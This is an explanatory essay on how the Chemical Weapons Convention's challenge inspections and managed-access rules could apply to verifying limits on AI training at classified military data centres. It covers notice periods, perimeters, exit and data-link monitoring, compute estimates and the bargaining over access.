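# Managed access from chemical weapons inspections, applied to classified AI facilities

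## Challenge inspections, managed access and the AI problem they might solve

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and has international inspectors check that its members comply. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any place in another member state, including a secret military site. Under managed access, the host state may negotiate limits on what inspectors see, touch and measure, but it must still answer the question that prompted the visit.

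An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI systems would face the problem that managed access was meant to solve, because some of the relevant computers may be inside military or intelligence facilities. No known agreement gives inspectors the right to enter such a facility and check what its computers have done. Managed access is part of treaty law for chemical weapons, but applying it to AI relies on proposals, calculations and precedents from other fields.

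AI developers also use "managed access" to mean releasing a model only to approved users, a practice unrelated to inspections.

### What the Convention bans and who checks

Members of the Convention undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories they have. Under the treaty's official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, policing, protection against chemical attack, and military uses that do not rely on the chemical being toxic. The same chemical can therefore be lawful in one building and a violation in another, so inspectors have to learn something about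 what a building is for, which a military host would often rather keep secret.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the checking. Its Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors. The Executive Council, made up of some of the member states, follows individual cases, and a Conference of all the members can take measures against a state that breaks the rules.

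Most of the inspectors' work is routine. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare the location and quantity of its chemical weapons, and any chemical weapons factory it has had since 1946. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to check the state's report, and they use instruments to monitor weapons awaiting destruction. They also inspect parts of the civilian chemical industry. Routine visits are a good test of what a state has declared, but they do little to uncover a site it left out.

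A member can demand a challenge inspection when it believes that another member may be in breach. It names a place, declared or undeclared, and inspectors go there solely to settle that question. Members should first try to clear up their doubts by consultation where they can, and a state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer it. However, a member can demand an inspection without consulting first. No such demand has yet led to a visit.

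### How the right of entry acquired its limits

Negotiators worked out these rules at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. In *Verification and Compliance* (February 1984), British diplomats argued for a "challenge element". They said routine inspections would give a high degree of confidence without causing political quarrels, but would reach only declared sites. Challenge inspections would deter cheating elsewhere, settle ambiguous cases and give other states early warning of a breach.

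The British authors also saw that governments might not agree to such inspections without a way to refuse them in exceptional cases. Their proposal allowed refusal but discouraged it. A state that turned inspectors away would have seven days to propose other on-site measures that could settle the matter beyond reasonable doubt. If it kept refusing, the case could go as far as the United Nations Security Council. The requirement to propose other measures is a clear forerunner of the later rule on alternative means, under which a host that withholds full access must try to offer other evidence.

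Two months later the United States went further. George Bush, then vice-president, presented a complete draft treaty in a speech recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984). The treaty's main novelty was an "open invitation", under which each party would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspection on short notice. Bush argued that chemical munitions look so much like ordinary ones, and the factories so much like commercial plants, that nobody can tell them apart without coming very close. In his view, hidden stocks were the hardest part of the problem, and only a real risk of detection would deter a state from keeping them. He granted that every government has secrets and that openness would have drawbacks for the United States, but said that his government would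 accept them.

The offer soon acquired a slogan, "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". Covington (1991), the senior chemical officer on the US Joint Staff, thought the slogan went well beyond what Washington had intended, since the United States had always opposed inspections that ignored national security, commercial secrets or the law. The difference hardly mattered for three years. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet Union immediately dismissed the American draft, although the draft later became the basis of the negotiating text. Then, on 6 August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal.

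Foreign inspections of American bases were now a real possibility. Taken literally, an invitation to every government site includes nuclear weapons laboratories and intelligence stations, where inspectors could learn a great deal unrelated to chemical weapons. Covington described the problem from the position of a challenged unit's commander, who would have to show that the unit was doing nothing banned without revealing the classified parts of its mission to an international team that might include Soviet observers.

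On 15 July 1991 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan made a joint proposal meant to make both duties possible at once. A state could still request a challenge inspection of any place at any time. The host and inspectors would then have up to six and a half days to negotiate a boundary around the site and a plan for what the inspectors could do inside it. The host would have the final say on what they inspected, but if it closed particular buildings to them, it would have to provide another way to resolve their concern. Covington called this arrangement "managed access" and acknowledged that its sponsors had deliberately weighted it toward protecting the host.

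The reaction cut across Cold War lines. France and Germany wanted more intrusive inspections than their allies had proposed, while China and the non-aligned states were unexpectedly favourable. Critics feared a treaty that nobody could verify. The British government, which had been running practice inspections at its own military sites, answered questions cautiously. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of the British Parliament, a member asked ten days after the proposal whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". Douglas Hogg, the Foreign Office minister, replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" remained essential, but he did not repeat the member's phrase.

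An Australian compromise draft followed in March 1992, then a chairman's text in June, which the United States accepted in July. The final wording, in Article IX, gives the host a right to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the Convention. It also obliges the host to provide access within the requested site and to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance. Article IX gives the host no general right to refuse access and omits the "final say" of the 1991 proposal. It relies on negotiation and on the inspectors' final report, which goes to every member state and must include their assessment of how much access and cooperation the host gave. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1997) counted 162 signatories and 74 ratifications two weeks before the treaty took effect.

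### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers process data supplied by developers and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's output. Using the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference. The same machines can often do both training and inference.

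Large training runs use thousands of specialised chips at once, in data centres that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections. Compute, the amount of calculation involved, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, reports that training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade. If that pace held after 2024, the largest runs of late 2026 would need more than 10^26 FLOP.

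If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Many proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements focus on compute because the alternatives are harder to verify. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings cannot prove much about it to an outside party. But chips are physical objects that can be counted, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

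Armed forces and intelligence agencies have reasons to train models on their own premises, since both the data and the purpose may be secret. Exempting these sites from an agreement would leave a large gap, because a state could hide any run by moving it to one. If the agreement covered them, the state would have to choose between declaring a site and concealing it, and concealment is risky. Wasil and colleagues list several ways to find a large data centre without entering it, including infrared satellite images, electricity use, customs and financial records, and reports from insiders. A government that means to stay within the limit could reasonably prefer to admit that the site exists and protect what is in it.

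The Convention offers a partial parallel, since it allows a member to keep one small facility that makes the most tightly controlled chemicals for permitted purposes, provided that the member declares the facility and lets inspectors in. The choice is still hypothetical for AI because no state is required to declare its training runs to international inspectors.

### Three claims inspectors might check

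A host that declared a military data centre and one training run there would in effect be claiming that the site holds a certain number of chips, that the declared run stayed within the agreed limit, and that nobody used the same machines for undeclared training.

Counting chips would be the most familiar kind of arms control inspection. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make 18 inspections a year to count and confirm specific pieces of hardware. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI chips could carry unique identifiers, which inspectors would compare with a declared inventory while also looking for signs of tampering. A count also puts a ceiling on how much the site can have computed. N chips, each capable of at most r operations a second, cannot perform more than N × r × T operations in T seconds. The ceiling holds only if the inspectors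 have counted every chip, and a closed room inside the site may hold more racks. Counting also carries a risk for the host. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location and computing capacity could give away other strategic information.

At a small site, the ceiling may also be enough to show that the declared run kept to its limit. If all the chips running at full speed since they arrived could not have reached the agreed number of operations, no run that took place only there can have exceeded it. At a large site, the ceiling may be far above the limit, so inspectors would need evidence about the run itself, such as chip logs and training records. The host keeps those records, and Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs as an obvious way to cheat. Even accurate records pose a problem at a classified site, because they may describe the model's design or training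 data.

Undeclared training on the same machines is the hardest issue to settle, because inspectors would have to establish that it did not happen. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. A declared run of 10^25 operations would take 29 days, leaving 336 days, enough for eleven more runs of the same size. The host may say that the chips spent this time answering analysts' questions with a finished model, simulating weapons, or standing idle. That may well be true, but the host may be unable to prove it without revealing secret work that the agreement does not cover.

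Past chemical production is easier for inspectors to detect than past computation, because production can leave residues that show up in samples, while a finished computation leaves little except the files and logs that somebody chose to keep. Wasil and colleagues accept that visits to data centres could probably detect unauthorised training only if chips were required to log their own activity. They also point out that many advanced chips already in circulation lack such mechanisms.

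All three claims concern a site that the host has declared. They do not cover a second data centre that the host left off its list, or the part of a run that took place there. Finding such a site would depend on satellites, informants and, if an agreement allowed them, challenge inspections of undeclared sites.

### Proposals for AI inspections and the state of talks

Wasil and colleagues suggested applying challenge inspections to AI in a 2024 survey of ten verification methods. Besides periodic visits to data centres and the permanent presence of inspectors, they mentioned the possibility of short-notice inspections on suspicion, modelled on the OPCW's. They gave the idea one sentence and did not propose a procedure. Elsewhere they came close to describing managed access without using the term, suggesting that inspectors might see enough to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under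 way, but not enough to learn what tasks the machines perform. They left open how a host and an inspection team would find that balance in a working military facility, a question on which the Convention has detailed rules.

Work since then has looked at other tools as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in its 2025 brief, does not propose challenge inspections. It lists audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own use, and protection for whistleblowers. It also raises the possibility of neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Much of its attention goes to hardware, yet the experts it cites disagree widely about whether hardware could serve for checks between states. The optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists think it impossible. With estimates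 that far apart, a procedure that relies mainly on people, covers and negotiated access deserves a look, even if it turns out to answer only some of the questions. By October 2026 the subject had reached writing for general readers, as in the survey of unilateral and bilateral methods by josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*

Governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have not got as far as inspections. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments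 also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that plans for the dialogue included sharing methods of testing AI systems. The dialogue resembles the consultation that should come before a challenge inspection under the Convention, but it sets no deadline for answers and provides for no inspection if the answers are unsatisfactory.

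Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

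Such a promise is about how armed forces use AI, so an inspector could count every chip in a data centre and confirm the size of every training run and still not know whether a state was keeping the promise. Neither report of the Shenzhen meeting mentions inspections. Three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with decisions pending on tariff cuts and the trade truce.

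## From the request to the gate: notice, perimeter and exit monitoring

No AI agreement sets a timetable for inspections, so the Convention's timetable is the one to test on a data centre. It is in Part X of the Verification Annex, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the full text. Most deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, the airport or port where they enter the host's territory. If the host gets the minimum notice and uses all the time each deadline allows, it has 120 hours between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. For most kinds of declared chemical facility, it has 39 hours.

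### The request and the notice

A state that wants an inspection sends a request to the Executive Council and the Director-General. The request names the host, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule the host may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General must acknowledge it within an hour. The exact location can follow, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the host at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive. The location should come with a site diagram, a proposed perimeter and, if possible, coordinates to the nearest second. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so the coordinates can pick out one large building on a base. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but the Executive Council can stop it by a three-quarters vote.

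The host may have much more warning than this. If a government first asks for clarification, which the host has ten days to give, the host is alerted long before the government names a site.

An AI treaty could move faster than the Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. It models its challenge inspections on the Convention's but cuts the ten days for clarification to five, on the grounds that digital developments spread quickly. A host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call from the treaty's own Executive Council. The council must agree by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country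 would know about a request aimed at its own territory before the 24 hours began.

A host could change little about the physical plant of a large data centre in twelve hours. Nvidia's GB200 systems hold up to 72 chips in a rack, so 100,000 chips fill almost 1,400 racks, all connected to power, cooling and network cables. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Taking one apart is quicker, but nobody could empty 1,400 racks overnight. A host could more easily remove chips in excess of the number it had declared. An extra 10,000 chips would fill about 140 racks, which fourteen lorries could take away at ten racks each.

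Computing is much easier to hide than hardware. An operator can stop a job in seconds and start a permitted one on the same chips. Altering the logs takes longer, depending on how many copies the system keeps, but hours may be enough. Short notice makes it harder to conceal hardware but does little to prevent the log tampering that Wasil and colleagues warn of, because the host can alter the logs while the inspectors are travelling.

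### Drawing the line around the site

The requesting state proposes the perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the perimeter encloses a security fence, it must also run at least 10 metres outside that fence. Inspectors redraw a perimeter that breaks these rules.

The host can accept the requested perimeter or propose another within 24 hours of the team's arrival. The alternative must contain all of the requested perimeter, so the host cannot use it to leave out a building it does not want inspected. It should also stay close to the original by meeting at least two of three tests: the enclosed area is not significantly larger, the distance between the two perimeters is short and uniform, and part of the requested perimeter is visible from the alternative.

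*Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995), a legal commentary, describes two rounds of talks for settling disagreements over the perimeter. The two sides negotiate at the point of entry for up to 24 hours, then continue at the site. The host must bring the inspectors to its proposed perimeter by hour 36, whether or not they have agreed to it. There, the inspectors can use location-finding equipment and local landmarks to check that they are at the right place. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after arriving, the host's proposed perimeter becomes final. That can be as late as hour 108, which is also the deadline for access.

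A host can therefore get its own larger perimeter by waiting, but it gains only distance and up to three days with the inspectors outside. It still has to provide access inside both that perimeter and the requested one.

At a data centre, those three days would help a state with something to hide, and so would a badly drawn perimeter. A perimeter around the computer hall alone could leave out the electrical substation, the cooling plant and the building that stores the logs, any of which might hold better evidence than the chips. Some of the evidence may be in another city, because operators can keep backups elsewhere and one training run can use several data centres linked by fibre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that states trying to evade a ban on large training runs would probably do so covertly, for instance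 by spreading a run over many sites. The Convention's procedure deals with one inspection site at a time, so an AI agreement would need a rule for connected sites, or at least for the records they hold.

### The faster track for declared facilities

The host cannot spend days arguing about the perimeter of a declared facility. If the requested perimeter matches the declared one or falls inside it, the declared perimeter is final, and the host must get the inspectors there within 24 hours of their arrival in the country. For chemical weapons stores, production plants and the parts of the chemical industry covered by this rule, the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan can take at most three hours. Access therefore begins within 27 hours of the inspectors' arrival, or 39 hours after notification if they gave the minimum notice.

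Managed access can start later at laboratories and test sites that a state has used mainly to develop chemical weapons. The host may first negotiate at the perimeter for up to 12 hours, so access must start by hour 36, which is 48 hours after notice. A classified AI facility is more like these laboratories than like a chemical plant, because the state has admitted that the facility exists but much of the work inside is military research. If negotiators copied the Convention, a military host would probably ask for the same 12 hours.

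| Latest time, in hours after inspectors reach the point of entry | Undeclared site | Most declared facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | 12 before | 12 before |
| Host starts recording departing vehicles | 12 | 12 |
| Host proposes another perimeter | 24 | Declared line applies |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 | 24 |
| Access begins | 108 | 27 |
| Inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | 192 | 111 |

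The last row adds the maximum inspection period of 84 hours to the latest time for access. A facility agreement could save more time. Some declared chemical sites have one that sets out beforehand where inspectors may go, and Gualtieri and colleagues note that access within the agreed boundaries must be unimpeded. For an AI site, the agreement could also list the network connections and the rooms that hold logs, so that nobody has to identify them under time pressure.

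### Watching the exits

By hour 12, the host must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter, by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, use chemical detection equipment supplied by the inspectors, or let some of the inspectors do the recording. It hands over its records when the team reaches the perimeter. From then on, the inspectors identify the exits and log, photograph and film the traffic. They can also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to look for exits the host has not mentioned. They work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the line and may not unreasonably hamper or delay the site's normal work.

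Inspectors may inspect departing vehicles, again under managed access. If the host does not grant full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected breach. People entering or leaving, all arriving vehicles, and the private passenger cars of departing staff are exempt from inspection.

With the minimum notice, the host does not have to record departures until 24 hours after it learns the location, which is late for a data centre. The fourteen lorries with the surplus chips could leave in that time without appearing in any log. At an undeclared site, the host's own records may be the only ones for up to another 24 hours.

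The exemption for people also matters more at an AI facility because a trained model, unlike a chemical reactor, can be carried out by one person. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The draft by Scher and colleagues would remove the exemption by letting officials from a member state inspect any people or vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before access. An intelligence agency might find this harder to accept than a visit to the computer hall, since foreign officials would see the faces of its staff.

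The Convention's inspectors can also use monitoring instruments and take samples of air, soil and waste water in the band outside the perimeter. At a data centre, the nearest equivalents would be measurements of heat from the cooling plant or of incoming electricity. Wasil and colleagues think energy use could give a reasonable approximation of the operations performed, though perhaps only good enough to catch large violations. Such readings would show whether the machines had been under heavy load since the inspectors arrived, but would not reliably show whether they were doing training or inference.

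### Data links as exits

Part X lists vehicles because chemical weapons have to leave a site in one. A model can also be sent out over a cable, and inspectors would not see this even if they filmed every gate from the minute of notice. A fibre link running at 100 gigabits a second carries two terabytes in 160 seconds, and a link a tenth as fast takes less than half an hour.

Computer security specialists limit this risk by capping the total data that can leave a building, which is called egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting models from theft, calls for hardware that enforces the cap, so that it works even when nobody notices an attempted theft. The AI company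 Anthropic already uses egress limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

A cap on outgoing data is workable for a site that sends out mostly text. To keep a two-terabyte model inside for 120 hours, all the outgoing links together would have to average less than about 4.6 megabytes a second. At roughly four bytes for each token, the short piece of text that a language model processes, this still allows more than a million tokens a second. A smaller model needs a tighter cap, because one with 100 billion parameters at one byte each would get out in 120 hours at only 0.23 megabytes a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses much better than model files do, so a site could work under a stricter cap than these figures suggest. But a centre that sends out satellite images or the results of weapons simulations might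 exceed any useful cap on an ordinary day, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* accepts that such cases need other controls.

Companies use these caps against thieves, but in an inspection the host would be the one with a reason to send the model out, and it owns the building and every router in it. Inspectors would have to find every cable, satellite dish and radio link that crosses the perimeter and fit each one with a meter that both sides trust. The meters could count bytes without decrypting anything, although a sudden rise in traffic might reveal that an operation was under way. A classified network with few outside connections would be easier to cover than a commercial cloud. Where there are too many links to watch all the time, inspectors could sample them. The online post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* describes an arrangement in which the inspected party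 cannot predict which link the other side will check, or when.

Limits on data links would also help with training runs that use several sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that each group can send answers to users but cannot exchange the much larger volumes of data that joint training needs. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. Somebody would have to install the restrictions and monitor them during normal operation. Inspectors who first reach the site 48 hours after notice could stop further joint training, but they would learn nothing about the data the sites had already exchanged.

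Exit monitoring also does not prevent deletion. A host that wants to hide a training run can erase the local files and keep a copy that it sent elsewhere months earlier.

### How much computing fits into the notice period

A hypothetical site has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Real jobs never reach the rated speed, so this example assumes 40 percent utilisation, which gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The site would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the 120 hours before access to an undeclared site, and about 5.6 × 10^24 in the 39 hours available for most declared facilities.

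Newer chips are considerably faster. Nvidia rates each processor in its GB200 systems at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and at about twice that in the less precise 8-bit format. With the same number of chips and the same utilisation, the whole site would perform 10^20 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Period, counted from the minimum notice | Hours | FLOP with H100-class chips | FLOP with GB200-class chips |
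|---|---|---|---|
| Until the host must log vehicles | 24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Until access, most declared facilities | 39 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Until access, declared weapons laboratories | 48 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Until access, undeclared sites | 120 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

Even the 39 hours at a declared facility are enough for the GB200-class site to match the largest training runs of 2024, which took about 10^25 FLOP. The H100-class site could train a smaller but still capable model in the same time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Their draft treaty would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. The H100-class site would pass that limit in about seven hours and the GB200-class site in under three, before a team travelling on 12 hours' notice had landed. Scher and colleagues'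 24-hour deadline for access is much stricter than the Convention's, but it would still give the H100-class site time to reach more than three times the limit.

These are upper limits. A host under suspicion would take a large risk by starting a new banned run just as the inspectors set off, and heat or power readings could expose the run once the inspectors reached the perimeter. The host would gain more by finishing a nearly complete run, sending the model away and wiping the disks. The notice period is most useful to a host with earlier work to hide, and that would still be true if the period were cut from five days to one.

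### Records that must exist before the request

For this reason, an inspection of a declared AI site would have to rely on evidence that was already out of the host's reach when the request arrived. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes this order of events in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Laboratories and data centre operators would keep records that show any tampering. A jointly run secretariat would check the operators' chip reports against inventories and other evidence, and would request managed access if it found a discrepancy.

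The inventory, which is the simplest part, would list each chip's identifier and location. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras to make sure declared chips stay in their data centres. Wasil and colleagues point to the numbered seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material, which show later inspectors whether anybody has opened a container. Cameras and seals would also deal with the fourteen lorries, if they were installed before the surplus chips arrived.

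Job logs are harder. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every piece of work with its type, chips, chip-hours and details such as the model and data involved. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be good accuracy for tracking a trend, but 6 percent of a year is 22 days, more than four times the longest notice period, so a site could hide a substantial run within the error. A classified site would also have to prove that its logs were genuine without handing them over, which is the purpose of tamper-evident training records.

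Inspectors can check the logs against physical measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, which include sensors that record power use and devices that intercept traffic between chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one kind of sensor, a coil that measures the electric current drawn by an AI chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running inference, and built a model of what permitted work looks like. The system caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the method would need some way to combine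 readings from many chips.

The more serious weakness is in the reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like, the system can learn to accept training as normal and raise no alarm. A reference recorded during a challenge inspection, after the host has had days to prepare, would be especially vulnerable. Inspectors would need to record the reference when they installed the sensors, under conditions they controlled, and store it where the host could not replace it.

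Much of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, found in the December 2026 summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools still could not be deployed. Inventories, cameras, seals and byte counters on outside links need less new development, and a state could install them at a declared military site before anyone agreed on how to verify training.

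If the recording equipment were in place, inspectors would use their 84 hours inside for a narrower purpose than at a chemical site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they might only examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. A data centre that the host never declared would have no earlier records to check. Inspectors arriving after 120 hours would probably still find the racks, the cabling and the power supply. This equipment could prove that the host should have declared the site, but it would reveal little about what the host had trained there.

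## The bargain over access: the right to protect secrets and the duty to answer

Once inspectors reach the perimeter, paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X govern their access. The host must provide access within the perimeter, but inspectors have no automatic right to open any particular door and must negotiate how much they see at each place.

Paragraph 41 requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional duties it has over property rights and searches. The host may take the measures it needs to protect national security, but it may not use these measures or its constitutional duties to conceal a breach of the Convention. Under paragraph 42, a host that gives less than full access to a place, an activity or information must make every reasonable effort to offer other ways of clearing up the suspicion. Under paragraph 49, it must also make every reasonable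 effort to show that each building, container or vehicle it has closed or covered has no connection with the suspected breach.

The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site also sets duties for the inspectors. They may use only the methods they need to clarify the suspicion. Wherever possible, they must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable and use more intrusive ones only when necessary. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspicion, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

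The relevance rule works fairly well for chemicals, because inspectors can test a sample for a nerve agent and ignore everything else in it. Relevant entries are harder to separate in a data centre's job log. Inspectors cannot tell whether a job was a banned training run or an intelligence operation outside the agreement until they know what it did, and by then they have learned the secret. An AI agreement would have to define the relevant facts beforehand, which might include the number of chips, the hours each one worked and the volume of data that passed between them.

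### How a negotiation runs

At the opening briefing, the host's site staff describe the layout, hand over a scale map showing every structure, and explain which employees and records are available. The host may also name equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then give the host a written plan listing the areas they want to enter and what they want to do there.

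The host can propose changes to the inspectors' plan at any stage, which the inspectors must consider but need not accept. However, the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, concludes that the plan does not control what happens inside the perimeter. It cites paragraph 47, which makes the extent of access, the inspectors' activities and the information they receive all subject to negotiation. On this reading, the inspectors need the host's agreement for everything they do there. In a routine inspection they have a general right to interview staff, read documents, take photographs and collect samples, but in a challenge inspection they must ask the host's permission for each.

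In a hypothetical case, another government suspects that a military data centre with three computer halls has carried out an undeclared training run. At the briefing, the host marks Hall C as sensitive because the machines there process intercepted communications. In their plan, the inspectors ask for entry to all three halls, the serial number of every chip and six months of job logs. The host opens Halls A and B, offers a view of Hall C from the doorway, and refuses to hand over the logs. The inspectors reply that they could do without the full logs if they had the electricity records for Hall C and a list of its jobs with the names removed. The host can agree, offer something else or refuse to go further.

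Paragraph 50 gives examples of how a host can meet its duty, such as letting inspectors look in from the doorway or, at the host's discretion, lifting part of a cover. At a chemical site, a glance through a door may be enough to show that a suspicious building holds radar equipment and no reactor vessels. At a data centre, inspectors would see the racks they expected to find and learn little from them.

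A host can gain by bargaining slowly, because the 84 hours allowed for the inspection include any bargaining after access begins, though not the briefings. The rule about starting with the least intrusive method also leaves the most revealing requests until last, when the least time remains.

### The measures a host may take

Paragraph 48 lists seven measures that a host may use to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent at an AI site.

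| Measure in paragraph 48 | Possible equivalent at a data centre |
|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Clearing desks and whiteboards |
| Shrouding displays, stores and equipment | Covering screens, rack labels and unusual hardware |
| Shrouding computers and electronic systems | Covering the racks |
| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Closing the software that assigns jobs to chips |
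| Limiting sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Limiting a measurement to an agreed yes or no |
| Letting inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of the contents of a building | Letting them choose halls, racks or logged jobs |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Sending one inspector into a secret hall |

Two of the seven measures concern computers, which the negotiators treated as incidental to the evidence. At a data centre the computers are the evidence, so an AI agreement that copied the list unchanged would allow a host to cover every rack and log off every terminal. Shrouding, random selection and restricted measurement are the most promising of the seven for AI and are examined more closely below.

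A host may also take measures beyond the seven listed, which, according to the American analysis, the negotiating states considered normal and reasonable. The analysis adds that the treaty does not define "sensitive installation", so a host can interpret the term broadly. The Convention's annex on confidentiality requires inspectors to respect the host's measures fully.

### When the host stops short

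A host that makes "every reasonable effort" has met its obligation even if the inspectors don't get an answer. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, in its analysis of paragraph 49, calls the provision "not an absolute requirement to demonstrate compliance".

According to the same analysis, a host can deny entry to buildings inside the perimeter. On this reading, the ten-metre rule prevents the requesting state from drawing the perimeter along a building's outer walls, which would make access within the perimeter mean access to the building. A host also, on this reading, needs a legitimate reason to invoke national security but does not have to disclose it.

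The 1991 proposal gave the host a "final say" that the treaty left out, and the American reading restores much of it. That reading is one government's interpretation, written to reassure a domestic audience, and other members don't have to share it. But it follows the treaty's wording closely, since nothing in these paragraphs lets inspectors enter a room over the host's objection.

The ban on concealing a breach is therefore difficult to enforce during the visit. A host hiding a breach can invent a secret and refuse access for the same stated reason as an innocent host protecting a real one. The inspectors can tell them apart only by the quality of the other evidence the host offers. If that evidence is poor, the member states have to decide how to interpret the inspectors' report.

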